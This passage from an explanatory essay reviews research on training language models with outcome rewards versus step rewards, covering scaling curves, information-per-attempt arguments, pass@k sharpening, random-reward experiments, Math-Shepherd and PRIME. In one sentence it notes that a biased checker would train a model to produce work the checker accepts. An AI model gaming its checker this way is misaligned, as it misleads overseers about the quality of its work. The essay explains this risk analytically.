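(The olympiad score comes from a later version of o3 than the Codeforces rating. OpenAI ran it after the contest, on problems newer than the model's training data.)

While reasoning, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and compared its outputs on small inputs with those of its faster solution. Engineers had designed similar testing for o1-ioi, but o3 did it within a single attempt. According to OpenAI, this behavior emerged from reinforcement learning and made the hand-engineered clustering and selection unnecessary.

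The episode closely follows Sutton's pattern. Human design helped at first, adding 57 olympiad points, and then a more general method overtook it. But o3 also had far more training than o1, and OpenAI didn't report a run of o3 with the human-designed procedure, so the scores show that o3 could win gold without that procedure but not whether it would still have helped. Much of the earlier gain also took little ingenuity. Selection added 407 points to o1-ioi's Codeforces rating, 285 of which came from rejecting programs that failed the public examples.

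OpenAI went further in this direction in 2025, when an ensemble of its general-purpose models placed sixth against 330 human contestants at that year's olympiad, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*. None of the models was trained specially for the event. Designed search is still in use, though. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* presents GenCluster, an engineered framework that brings freely downloadable models up to gold level. This is consistent with Sutton's second observation, since human design may well help a weaker model.

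Programming contests have test suites, so these results also fit the view that gains come where answers are easy to check. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs on which slow tests had limited R1's training, fits that view slightly less well. o3 beat o1 on it by 22.8 points, a gain OpenAI attributes to much more computation. A developer with more money may simply be able to pay for running slow tests.

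### Curves that level off

For the bitter-lesson reading to hold, training with outcome rewards has to keep improving models as computation grows. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured this in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems held out from training. They then fitted this curve:

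$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of computation $C$. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises.

Two hypothetical recipes both start at 20%. The fast one has a ceiling of 50%, with $B = 2$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 1$. The slow one has a ceiling of 60%, with $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2$.

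| Computation | Fast recipe, low ceiling | Slow recipe, high ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 33% |
| 4 | 48% | 47% |
| 16 | 50% | 56% |
| 64 | 50% | 59% |

A researcher with only four units of computation would choose the wrong recipe. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this, which they discuss under the heading "Embracing the Bitter Lesson". Small batches of problems, for example, gave better results than large ones early in training but worse results later. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the performance it could eventually reach.

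Two more technical choices raised the ceiling. The first was the formula that turns advantages into updates. With ordinary clipping, a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has changed too much. Formulas that cap the token's weight but still use it in the update, or that apply the limit to whole attempts, reached a clearly higher ceiling. The second choice was numerical precision. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains the model round numbers differently, so they compute slightly different probabilities for each token. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

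Using a larger model also raised the performance ceiling substantially, and the larger model passed the small one's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Most other choices mainly affected how quickly performance improved, including how the algorithm averages over tokens, whether it divides advantages by the standard deviation, and whether it penalises long answers.

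The division between ceiling and speed isn't firm. When the researchers combined the best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, and then reversed them one at a time, most versions ended near the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the update formula and the precision fix then made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling. The ceilings of three identical runs varied by about 0.02.

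Their largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half, so returns to outcome-reward training can be steady and predictable at that scale, at least in mathematics. A pass rate that levels off doesn't by itself contradict Sutton, because it can't exceed 100% and each ceiling applies to one model with one set of training problems. Computation can also go into a larger model or longer attempts, which move the ceiling.

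It is less clear how well such forecasts hold outside mathematics. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both a curve that levels off and a straight line against the logarithm of computation. How well the fits predicted later training depended on the mix of training problems and the subject tested. Khatri and colleagues left denser rewards, which score more than the final result, to future work. Their curves show that outcome rewards scale, but the bitter-lesson reading also predicts that they scale better than hand-designed step signals, which the study did not test.

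### What earlier training adds

Khatri and colleagues started each series of runs from a fixed model, but a developer also has to decide how much compute to use for pretraining before reinforcement learning begins. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this trade-off in chess, where models can be small enough to train many times. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then trained them by reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward of 1 if every move in its solution was correct and 0 otherwise.

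Most runs stopped before levelling off, so the researchers used a straight-line approximation:

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$L$ is the model's prediction error at the end of pretraining, $N$ is its number of parameters, and $T$ is the number of tokens it was pretrained on. $C_{\text{RL}}$ is the computation used for reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount of computation. For a given model, each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$ adds the same number of points, $g(N,T)$.

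Models with lower prediction error after pretraining scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.99. Models that had seen more games in pretraining also improved faster. A weakly pretrained model gained little from starting reinforcement learning early, but the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. A smaller experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same effects of pretraining on both the score and the speed of improvement.

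This favours the bitter-lesson reading insofar as it was best to devote a larger share of the available compute to training on outcome rewards as total compute grew. But the law covers only outcome rewards. The chess environment already checked every move, so it could also have supplied step rewards, and measuring the same curve for those would have tested the reading more directly.

### The price of another ten points

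In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that steady returns can still require too much compute. He used graphs that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. Using 100 times as much compute for o1's reinforcement learning raised its AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, while letting the finished model think for 100 times as long raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimated that matching the second gain through training alone would take 10,000 times as much training compute. The o3 graph is roughly consistent with this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over the same increase.

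OpenAI didn't say exactly what the compute axis on its graph measured. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it probably shows only the compute used for reasoning training. The earliest version of o1 on the graph used 10,000 times less compute than o3 and still scored about 25%, which would be unlikely if the axis included pretraining.

Such increases had been affordable because reinforcement learning started with so little computation. Khatri and colleagues put the computation for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of that used for its pretraining. A tenfold increase would raise the total training cost by about a third, but a second would more than triple the total. Ord therefore expected that one more tenfold increase might be the last cheap one.

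*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis of how OpenAI and Anthropic, combined, divided their computation. Between early 2024 and late 2026, pretraining fell from 67% of the total to 7%, while reinforcement learning and other later training rose from 5% to 55%. These figures don't measure returns, and they cover more than training with outcome rewards. Still, the companies can see their own scaling curves, and they evidently thought more training was worth paying for.

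### At most one bit per attempt

Earlier that month, Ord had offered a reason to expect poor returns in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. It carries less when the result is easy to guess in advance. If an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in its reward is:

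$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At a success rate of 1%, the two terms are 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066 and 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.014, which add up to about 0.08 bits per attempt. Most attempts fail, and because failure is expected, each one gives the model almost no information, even though the model may have written 10,000 tokens in that attempt.

In pretraining, every token is a small test of the model's predictions. Ord estimates that each one supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining, after the model has learned the more predictable features of text. Dividing the reward's information by the length of the attempt gives the comparison:

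| Success rate | Tokens per attempt | Bits per attempt | Bits per token | Pretraining's advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 30,000 times |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.000008 | about 370,000 times |
| 50% | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.000001 | 3 million times |

The formula also helps explain why developers choose problems that a model solves 20–80% of the time. In that range, each reward carries at least 0.72 bits of information, about nine times as much as on a problem the model solves 1% of the time.

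Outcome rewards provide less feedback per unit of work as tasks get longer. Lambert's slides include figures from a Microsoft AI production run in which half of the software engineering attempts took at least 93 minutes. A pass-or-fail reward would supply at most one bit of feedback for each attempt. In Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, Lambert doubts that outcome rewards will repeat their success in mathematics and code on tasks that take hours or days to give feedback.

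On its own, the argument supports step rewards. Fifty pass-or-fail step scores could carry up to 50 bits instead of one, though they would carry less if one step's score helped predict the next. Ord suggests giving partial credit to get more information from an attempt, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

The argument also explains less about the scaling curves than the huge ratios suggest. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computation for the same gain, its curve on a logarithmic scale would move to the right but keep the same slope. The slope becomes shallower only if the disadvantage grows during training, which can happen when attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the computation allows only about ten times as many steps.

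### Why a few bits can be enough

Counting bits doesn't measure how relevant they are to a task. Ord acknowledges this, pointing out that success or failure is nearly always relevant, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment seldom is. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) bases its reply on that difference. Pretraining supplies a great deal of information about the next token, but most of it is irrelevant to whether the model can solve a particular problem, while the little information in an outcome reward all concerns success.

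The essay's best evidence comes from training a model to copy its own successful attempts, which gives a learning signal on every token. If the number of bits were decisive, this should easily beat reinforcement learning on the same kind of attempts, but the essay reports that it does worse in practice.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) tested how small a useful change to a model can be. The researchers froze a model of about 7 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker raised accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school problems that DeepMind had used in 2022, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions reached only 83%. With 120 numbers, reinforcement learning reached 95% and imitation reached 84%.

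Their explanation is that repeated attempts separate the useful features of a solution from the accidental ones. Features that help occur more often in rewarded attempts, while irrelevant differences in wording average out. A single written solution doesn't show which words matter, so a model trained to imitate it uses its limited capacity on all of them. The result is striking, but there may have been very little left to learn, since the starting model was already competent at these problems and similar ones may have appeared in its pretraining data.

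*LoRA Without Regret*, by Thinking Machines, reports a less extreme test using adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model. With an adapter of about 3 million parameters, a model learned mathematics by reinforcement learning as well as it did when all 8 billion of its own parameters could change. On large collections of written examples, small adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. Thinking Machines had predicted the reinforcement learning result by calculating that its training run on MATH problems could supply at most 320,000 bits of information. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts supplied no more than 5.3 million bits, about two-thirds of a megabyte. Ord's upper limit therefore seems to be a useful guide to how much a model has to store, but a poor guide to how much its performance can improve.

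*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* also restates the bitter lesson in statistical terms. More computation can overcome variance, which is random error that shrinks as a system averages over more attempts, but not bias, which is systematic error that remains however many attempts the system makes. The reward for the flawed algebra solution is a random error, while a step scorer that penalises every corrected detour is biased.

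The essay is openly speculative, but its account explains how hand-designed signals can help at small scale, where noise is the main obstacle, and hurt as scale grows. The account gives no reason to reject an accurate step signal, and it assumes that the final reward measures the right thing. If a checker consistently accepts bad work, the outcome reward is biased too, and more computation will train the model to produce work that the checker accepts. The bitter-lesson reading therefore depends on a reliable checker, which is the condition emphasised in the cheap-checker reading.

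Ord attributes reinforcement learning's success to deep improvement on a narrow set of tasks. Outcome rewards improve a model at the tasks developers choose, while pretraining improves it at thousands of subjects that nobody specifically chose. Cheng and colleagues found partial support for this when they trained two models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

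The reply to Ord accepts a similar limit, that outcome rewards carry too little information to teach a model language from scratch. When a base model almost never succeeds at a task, developers first train it further on text that resembles the task until some of its attempts succeed.

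## Sutton's objection: how much of the ability came from human data

Outcome rewards can only reinforce attempts that a model already makes, and a base model learns to make them mostly from human-written text. Rich Sutton therefore doubts that language models are a good example of his bitter lesson, as he explained in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

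Sutton agreed that language models use massive computation, but he also called them "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Adding more of that knowledge improves the models and feels good to developers, as it did in his earlier cases. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to perform much better and scale further. If they do, language models will be another instance of the bitter lesson, as the approach that relied on human knowledge and was overtaken.

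Patel asked why reinforcement learning couldn't start from a language model, since such models had already reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is "more like standard planning", and that the system can have a clear goal, to find the proof. In the physical world, a system has to learn what its actions lead to. Sutton therefore doubts that success in mathematics will carry over. Those who attribute that success to answers being easy to check share his doubt, but his reason is that the rules of mathematics are known in advance.

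He also answered that in every past case of the bitter lesson, researchers could have started with human knowledge and then applied the scalable method. In practice, he said, this has "always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into the approach they know, though nothing in principle makes it a bad idea.

Sutton's alternative can also reinforce steps before the final reward arrives. When Patel raised the case of founding a company, where the payoff may take ten years, Sutton proposed a learned value function, like the one his essay credits in Go. Progress raises the function's estimate of eventual success, and that increase immediately reinforces the step that caused it.

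### The era of experience

That April, Sutton had made the positive case with David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) distinguishes rewards based on human prejudgement from *grounded* rewards, which measure what an action caused. A human can supply either kind. An expert who rates a cake recipe by reading it is prejudging it, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. Prejudgement limits an agent to strategies that the rater can appreciate.

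They list *Let's Verify Step by Step* among methods designed to imitate human thinking. They also warn against training models to match experts' answers, since an agent trained that way 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms. Training with an answer key therefore depends on human judgement more than it first appears. This matters little for an equation like 2x + 3 = 7, whose answer anyone can check, but much more in fields where the experts may be wrong.

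Silver and Sutton nevertheless counted DeepSeek's work as a success for self-generated data. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof assistant.

In 2026 Sutton returned to the question with Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, on Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He now called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they first allowed enormous scaling and then ran into the limits of the internet's data. He called synthetic training data "a big mistake". Javed objected that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good. To train a drone that navigates by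 echolocation, a developer would first need experts to work out the right data, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

Sutton and Javed were milder about human data as a starting point than Sutton had been with Patel. Sutton said there is nothing wrong with prior knowledge, and Javed accepted as much pretraining as developers want. Their main complaint was that a model's weights stop changing once people start using it. That limitation is serious, but it applies equally to a model trained on step labels and one trained on outcome rewards.

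### Human data as a starting point

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. He compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were a necessary stage between water wheels and solar panels. He argued that no one could have trained a model to win olympiad gold by reinforcement learning from scratch, because the model needed human data to get started. Still, he accepted many of Sutton's criticisms and expected the successors of language models to follow Sutton's vision.

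Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a similar defence in *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025). He noted that a newborn zebra can run within a few dozen minutes, which it could hardly have learned by twitching its muscles at random. Evolution supplied the zebra's starting point, and he argued that pretraining does the same for language models: "pretraining is our crappy evolution". But he conceded that people shape these models at every stage, from the text to the mix of reinforcement learning tasks. He concluded that they follow the bitter lesson only in a practical sense, compared with much of what came before.

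The Go programs are a test of Sutton's "always". AlphaGo first learned from human games, while AlphaZero learned only by playing itself. AlphaZero was stronger, and Sutton credits the absence of human knowledge. But the programs also had different architectures, as Patel pointed out in the interview, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the human games. AlphaGo, which came first, was also superhuman, and AlphaProof started from human proofs too. So starting from human knowledge has sometimes worked very well, even if a system without it later did better.

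It is also unclear how far the Go result extends to language. When a beginner plays itself at Go, one side wins, so even random play produces useful rewards. A model that writes random tokens will practically never solve an equation, so it would have no successes to learn from. Karpathy calls Go a simple, closed environment with no obvious counterpart in messy reality. Silver has since founded a company to try the approach beyond Go anyway. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin announce Sequoia's investment in a system meant to discover all knowledge through its own experience, with no pretraining. If it works, it will be much better evidence for Sutton's position than AlphaZero is.

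### What the base model could already do

Researchers can measure how much outcome training adds by comparing a model before and after it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave both versions many attempts at each problem and measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts at a problem and $c$ are correct, the estimate for that problem is:

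$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With two correct attempts out of eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. They tested it on 821 similar problems and on 500 from the MATH dataset:

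| Training steps | Olympiad-level, pass@1 | Olympiad-level, pass@256 | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training greatly improved the model's accuracy on the first attempt, but by the end of training, the base model solved more problems than the trained model when each had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover with other models, and in code and visual reasoning as well as mathematics.

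Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves the first problem on 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Pass@1 has risen to 45%, while pass@256 has fallen to 50%. Researchers call this *sharpening*, because training concentrates the model on solutions it could already produce.

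Other checks supported this finding. On AIME 2024, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model had solved those 19 and four others. To see whether the base model had mainly been guessing, the researchers read its solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1's solutions beat its base model at every $k$, so a stronger teacher could add abilities that outcome rewards hadn't.

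Yue and colleagues attribute the limit to pretraining, the head start that Patel and Karpathy defend. Pretraining lets a model earn its first rewards, but attempts that stray far from what it learned there are usually nonsense and score zero, so training pushes the model back towards what it already knew. This supports Sutton's worry that human data can hold a system back, although the system would have earned no rewards without that data.

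Sharpening makes a model's first attempt more likely to succeed, which is real progress because a person without an answer key can't tell which of 256 attempts is right. The training lasted only 450 steps, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and the researchers left open whether much longer training would let a trained model surpass its base.

### Attempts to reopen the question

The best-known reply, ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), came from longer training runs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises the argument that, given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time, a model can discover new solutions and learn to repeat them. The survey describes the wider debate as unresolved.

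But a falling average can hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems, so total pass@256 still fell. Chance could account for some of the gains. A problem with a 0.2% success rate has about a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, and might then be solved in the next 256 without any training. Chance less easily explains a second experiment, in which training updates came only from the group of problems with no successes in eight attempts. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

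The model's starting point may also matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning mostly sharpened a model that had already been trained on written solutions to the same questions, but it improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint. The starting point can't fully explain the crossover, because Yue and colleagues also started their mathematics runs from base models. Some of their curves also crossed only after hundreds of attempts, which a pass@32 measurement would miss.

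*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening, which makes a model more reliable at steps it can already do, can itself produce new abilities. Suppose a problem has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts are almost certain to fail. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 80% per step, it will solve the long problem 1.2% of the time, and its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) will be 95%.

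Results from November 2026 still conflict on whether training expands or shrinks coverage. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a model with 14 billion parameters raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that a model with 1 billion parameters improved on both measures, with pass@1 on grade-school problems rising from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They read this as evidence that the model already had the knowledge before this training. The high starting pass@256 supports their reading, but the rise is also consistent with training having added a little. Their better evidence is that simple classifiers applied inside the model detected planted reasoning mistakes about equally well at all 13 stages of training.

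These experiments suggest that outcome training mostly helps a model solve more reliably the problems it could already sometimes solve, and can add some new ones near the limit of its ability. They don't establish a fixed limit on what such training can add, because the models were far smaller than DeepSeek's and 256 failed attempts is an arbitrary threshold for deciding that a base model can't solve a problem.

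### Training with random rewards

If much of the ability is already in the base model, even a poor reward might bring it out. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct.

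Random rewards carry no information about which attempts are right, so something else must have caused the gain. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* points to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on how far each update can change a probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise only to 0.12, while a token at 0.9 is unaffected because it would reach the maximum probability of 1 first. Clipping therefore holds back increases in unlikely tokens more than in likely ones, and over many random updates the model does more of what it already tended to do. For this Qwen model, that included writing its reasoning in the style of computer code, which often led to correct answers.

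*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the effect with Qwen but not with Meta's Llama, and attributed the difference to contamination, meaning that the test problems had probably appeared in Qwen's pretraining data. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, when shown the first 60% of each MATH problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could reconstruct 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

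The size of the effect is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including this one, understated how well the models did before training. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work, gives the two competing starting scores as 49.4% and 64.3%. With the higher score, the gain from random rewards falls from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the gain from correct rewards falls to 14.2. Part of the apparent improvement may have come from learning to respond properly to the test prompt.

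None of these explanations is generally accepted. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to matter and reports gains outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens and rewarded attempts by coin toss. In Llama and OLMo-2 models as well as Qwen, the results depended sharply on whether the prompt still included instructions to solve a mathematics problem. The instructions alone can apparently draw out relevant behaviour, which random updates then sometimes strengthen.

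Given these experiments, small gains on old benchmarks are weak evidence that a reward taught a model to reason. The experiments don't show that training can do without a checker, since random rewards helped little on AIME 2025, whose problems are too recent for these models to have seen.

### Where the human knowledge went

*DeepSeek-R1* discloses that the 14.8 trillion tokens of text used to pretrain R1-Zero's base model included "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data deliberately, but some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select and improve the good ones. Although R1-Zero skipped the stage of imitating written solutions, its pretraining data already contained a great many of them.

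The shift of January 2025 removed human judgement from the scoring of intermediate steps. R1-Zero was also trained without the solutions that people normally write or select for a model to imitate. The pretraining text still contained human knowledge, and training came to depend more on problems and checkers that people had prepared. Patel, summarising Sutton's case, calls such training environments "human furnished playgrounds".

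Models trained with step labels also relied on pretraining text, so it would be misleading to say that all of this knowledge moved. Outcome rewards changed how the amount of human work grows, because answer keys, unlike step labels, remain usable as the model changes. The bitter-lesson reading is defensible as a claim about this difference, but not as a claim that models learned to reason without human knowledge.

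Outcome rewards need a base model that sometimes succeeds, which also makes it harder to test the two readings against each other. The internet contains plenty of worked mathematics and code, but far fewer step-by-step records of someone completing a week of office work. If outcome rewards stop improving the model on such work, the reason may be that checking the results is expensive, or that the base model saw too few examples to succeed even sometimes.

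## Step rewards computed by machines instead of labelled by people

A developer with an answer key can compute a score for each step, which makes credit assignment easier without paying people to read the solutions. DeepSeek tried computed step signals and abandoned them without publishing measurements. Other groups have published measurements, mostly for models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

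### Counting successes from each step

The best-known use of sampled completions to score steps comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*. They have a second model, the completer, finish a solution several times from a given step, and a program compares the final answers with the answer key. If $N$ completions end in answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and the correct answer is $a^*$, the step can receive either of two labels:

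$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\text{number of } a_j \text{ equal to } a^*}{N} \qquad\qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 6 of 8 completions succeed after step 3 of a solution, but only 1 of 8 succeeds after step 4. The soft labels are 0.75 and 0.125, so step 4 lowered the estimated chance of success by 0.625. Something probably went wrong in step 4, and the method detected it without examining the mathematics. Eight completions give only a rough estimate. The standard error of the difference is about 0.19, so a fall from 6 successes to 5 could easily be due to chance.

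Hard labels would miss the mistake, because both steps led to at least one successful completion and therefore get a 1. Bad steps are also more likely to pass as the number of completions grows. If the completer recovers from a bad step 10% of the time, the step has a 34% chance of passing with four completions and a 57% chance with eight. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions, but less accurate with more. They still trained their step scorer on hard labels, which worked with standard training software, and found that soft labels made no substantial difference to its performance.

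Math-Shepherd labelled the steps of about 440,000 solutions, using eight completions per step. On MATH problems, the resulting scorer ranked solutions better than one trained on the human labels in PRM800K. This wasn't a fair test of human labels, though, because PRM800K's labellers had judged solutions written by GPT-4, while the scorers had to rank solutions written by a Llama model.

Wang and colleagues also used their scorer as a reward in reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had left out. Rewarding every step raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while a single reward at the end, from a learned outcome scorer, raised it to 31.3%. On GSM8K, step rewards raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%, and outcome rewards to 81.8%. Unlike the later R1-Zero, neither method used the answer key directly as the reward.

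After the scorer had been used to train the model with reinforcement learning, it no longer chose solutions better than a majority vote did. Before that training, choosing among 256 solutions by step scores solved 37.3% of 500 MATH problems, against 35.1% for a majority vote. Afterwards, step scores solved 41.1%, against 42.3% for the majority vote. Keeping the scorer up to date with the model would mean sampling new completions throughout training, and *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such methods need about ten times as many rollouts.

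### PRIME: step rewards without step labels

Cui and colleagues' method, PRIME, derives a reward for every token from a model trained only on whether the checker marked each whole attempt correct, so it needs no completions.

The underlying idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). It uses two copies of a language model. One copy, the reference, stays fixed, and the other learns to be the scorer. The score of a whole attempt $y$ is the logarithm of its probability under the scorer divided by its probability under the reference, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Training raises this score for attempts that the checker accepts and lowers it for those that it rejects. Since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the logarithm splits into a sum:

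$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{scorer}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{scorer}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Each term of the sum is the *implicit reward* of one token. PRIME sets $\beta$ to 0.05. If a token has a probability of 0.2 under the reference and 0.4 under the scorer, its reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or +0.035. If the scorer's probability is instead 0.05, the reward is −0.069. Roughly speaking, a token gets a positive reward when it is more typical of successful attempts.

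Each training step in PRIME goes as follows:

1. The model writes four attempts at each of 256 problems, and the checker scores them.
2. The algorithm drops problems that the model finds too easy or too hard.
3. The scorer computes a reward for every token of the remaining attempts.
4. The scorer learns from the checker's verdicts on those attempts.
5. The algorithm combines the token rewards with the outcome rewards and updates the model.

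Leaving out an optional discount for later rewards, the advantage of the token at position $t$ is:

$$A_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \big(r(y_s) - b_{\text{token}}\big) + \big(r_{\text{outcome}}(y) - b_{\text{outcome}}\big)$$

The two baselines, $b_{\text{token}}$ and $b_{\text{outcome}}$, are averages over the other attempts at the same problem. A token gets credit for its own reward, the rewards of the tokens after it and the final result.

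Cui and colleagues found that they had to keep updating the scorer during training. A scorer they left unchanged became less accurate as the model changed, while one they kept updating became more accurate. A scorer that started as a copy of the model also worked better than one they had first trained on 500,000 extra examples. They suspect that a copy is better matched to the attempts it has to score.

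Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics, after a short stage of imitation. Over 240 steps, its average accuracy on seven mathematics and coding tests rose from 28.8% to 41.0%, compared with 36.9% using outcome rewards alone. PRIME also reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps, though the reduction in computation is smaller because PRIME also has to run and train the scorer. They continued the PRIME run to 592 steps, where it averaged 43.9%. They stopped the outcome-only run at 240, so the experiment doesn't show which would have levelled off higher. When they skipped the imitation stage, as DeepSeek had for R1-Zero, PRIME improved quickly and then levelled off after about 50 steps.

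### Is an outcome reward inherently less informative?

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) approached the question mathematically. They consider a fixed collection of attempts for which a learner sees only the total reward of each attempt. The learner can still estimate a reward for every step, by choosing values whose sums match the totals as closely as possible. For any policy $\pi$, let $J(\pi)$ be its true expected reward and $\hat{J}(\pi)$ its expected reward according to the estimates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor:

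$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

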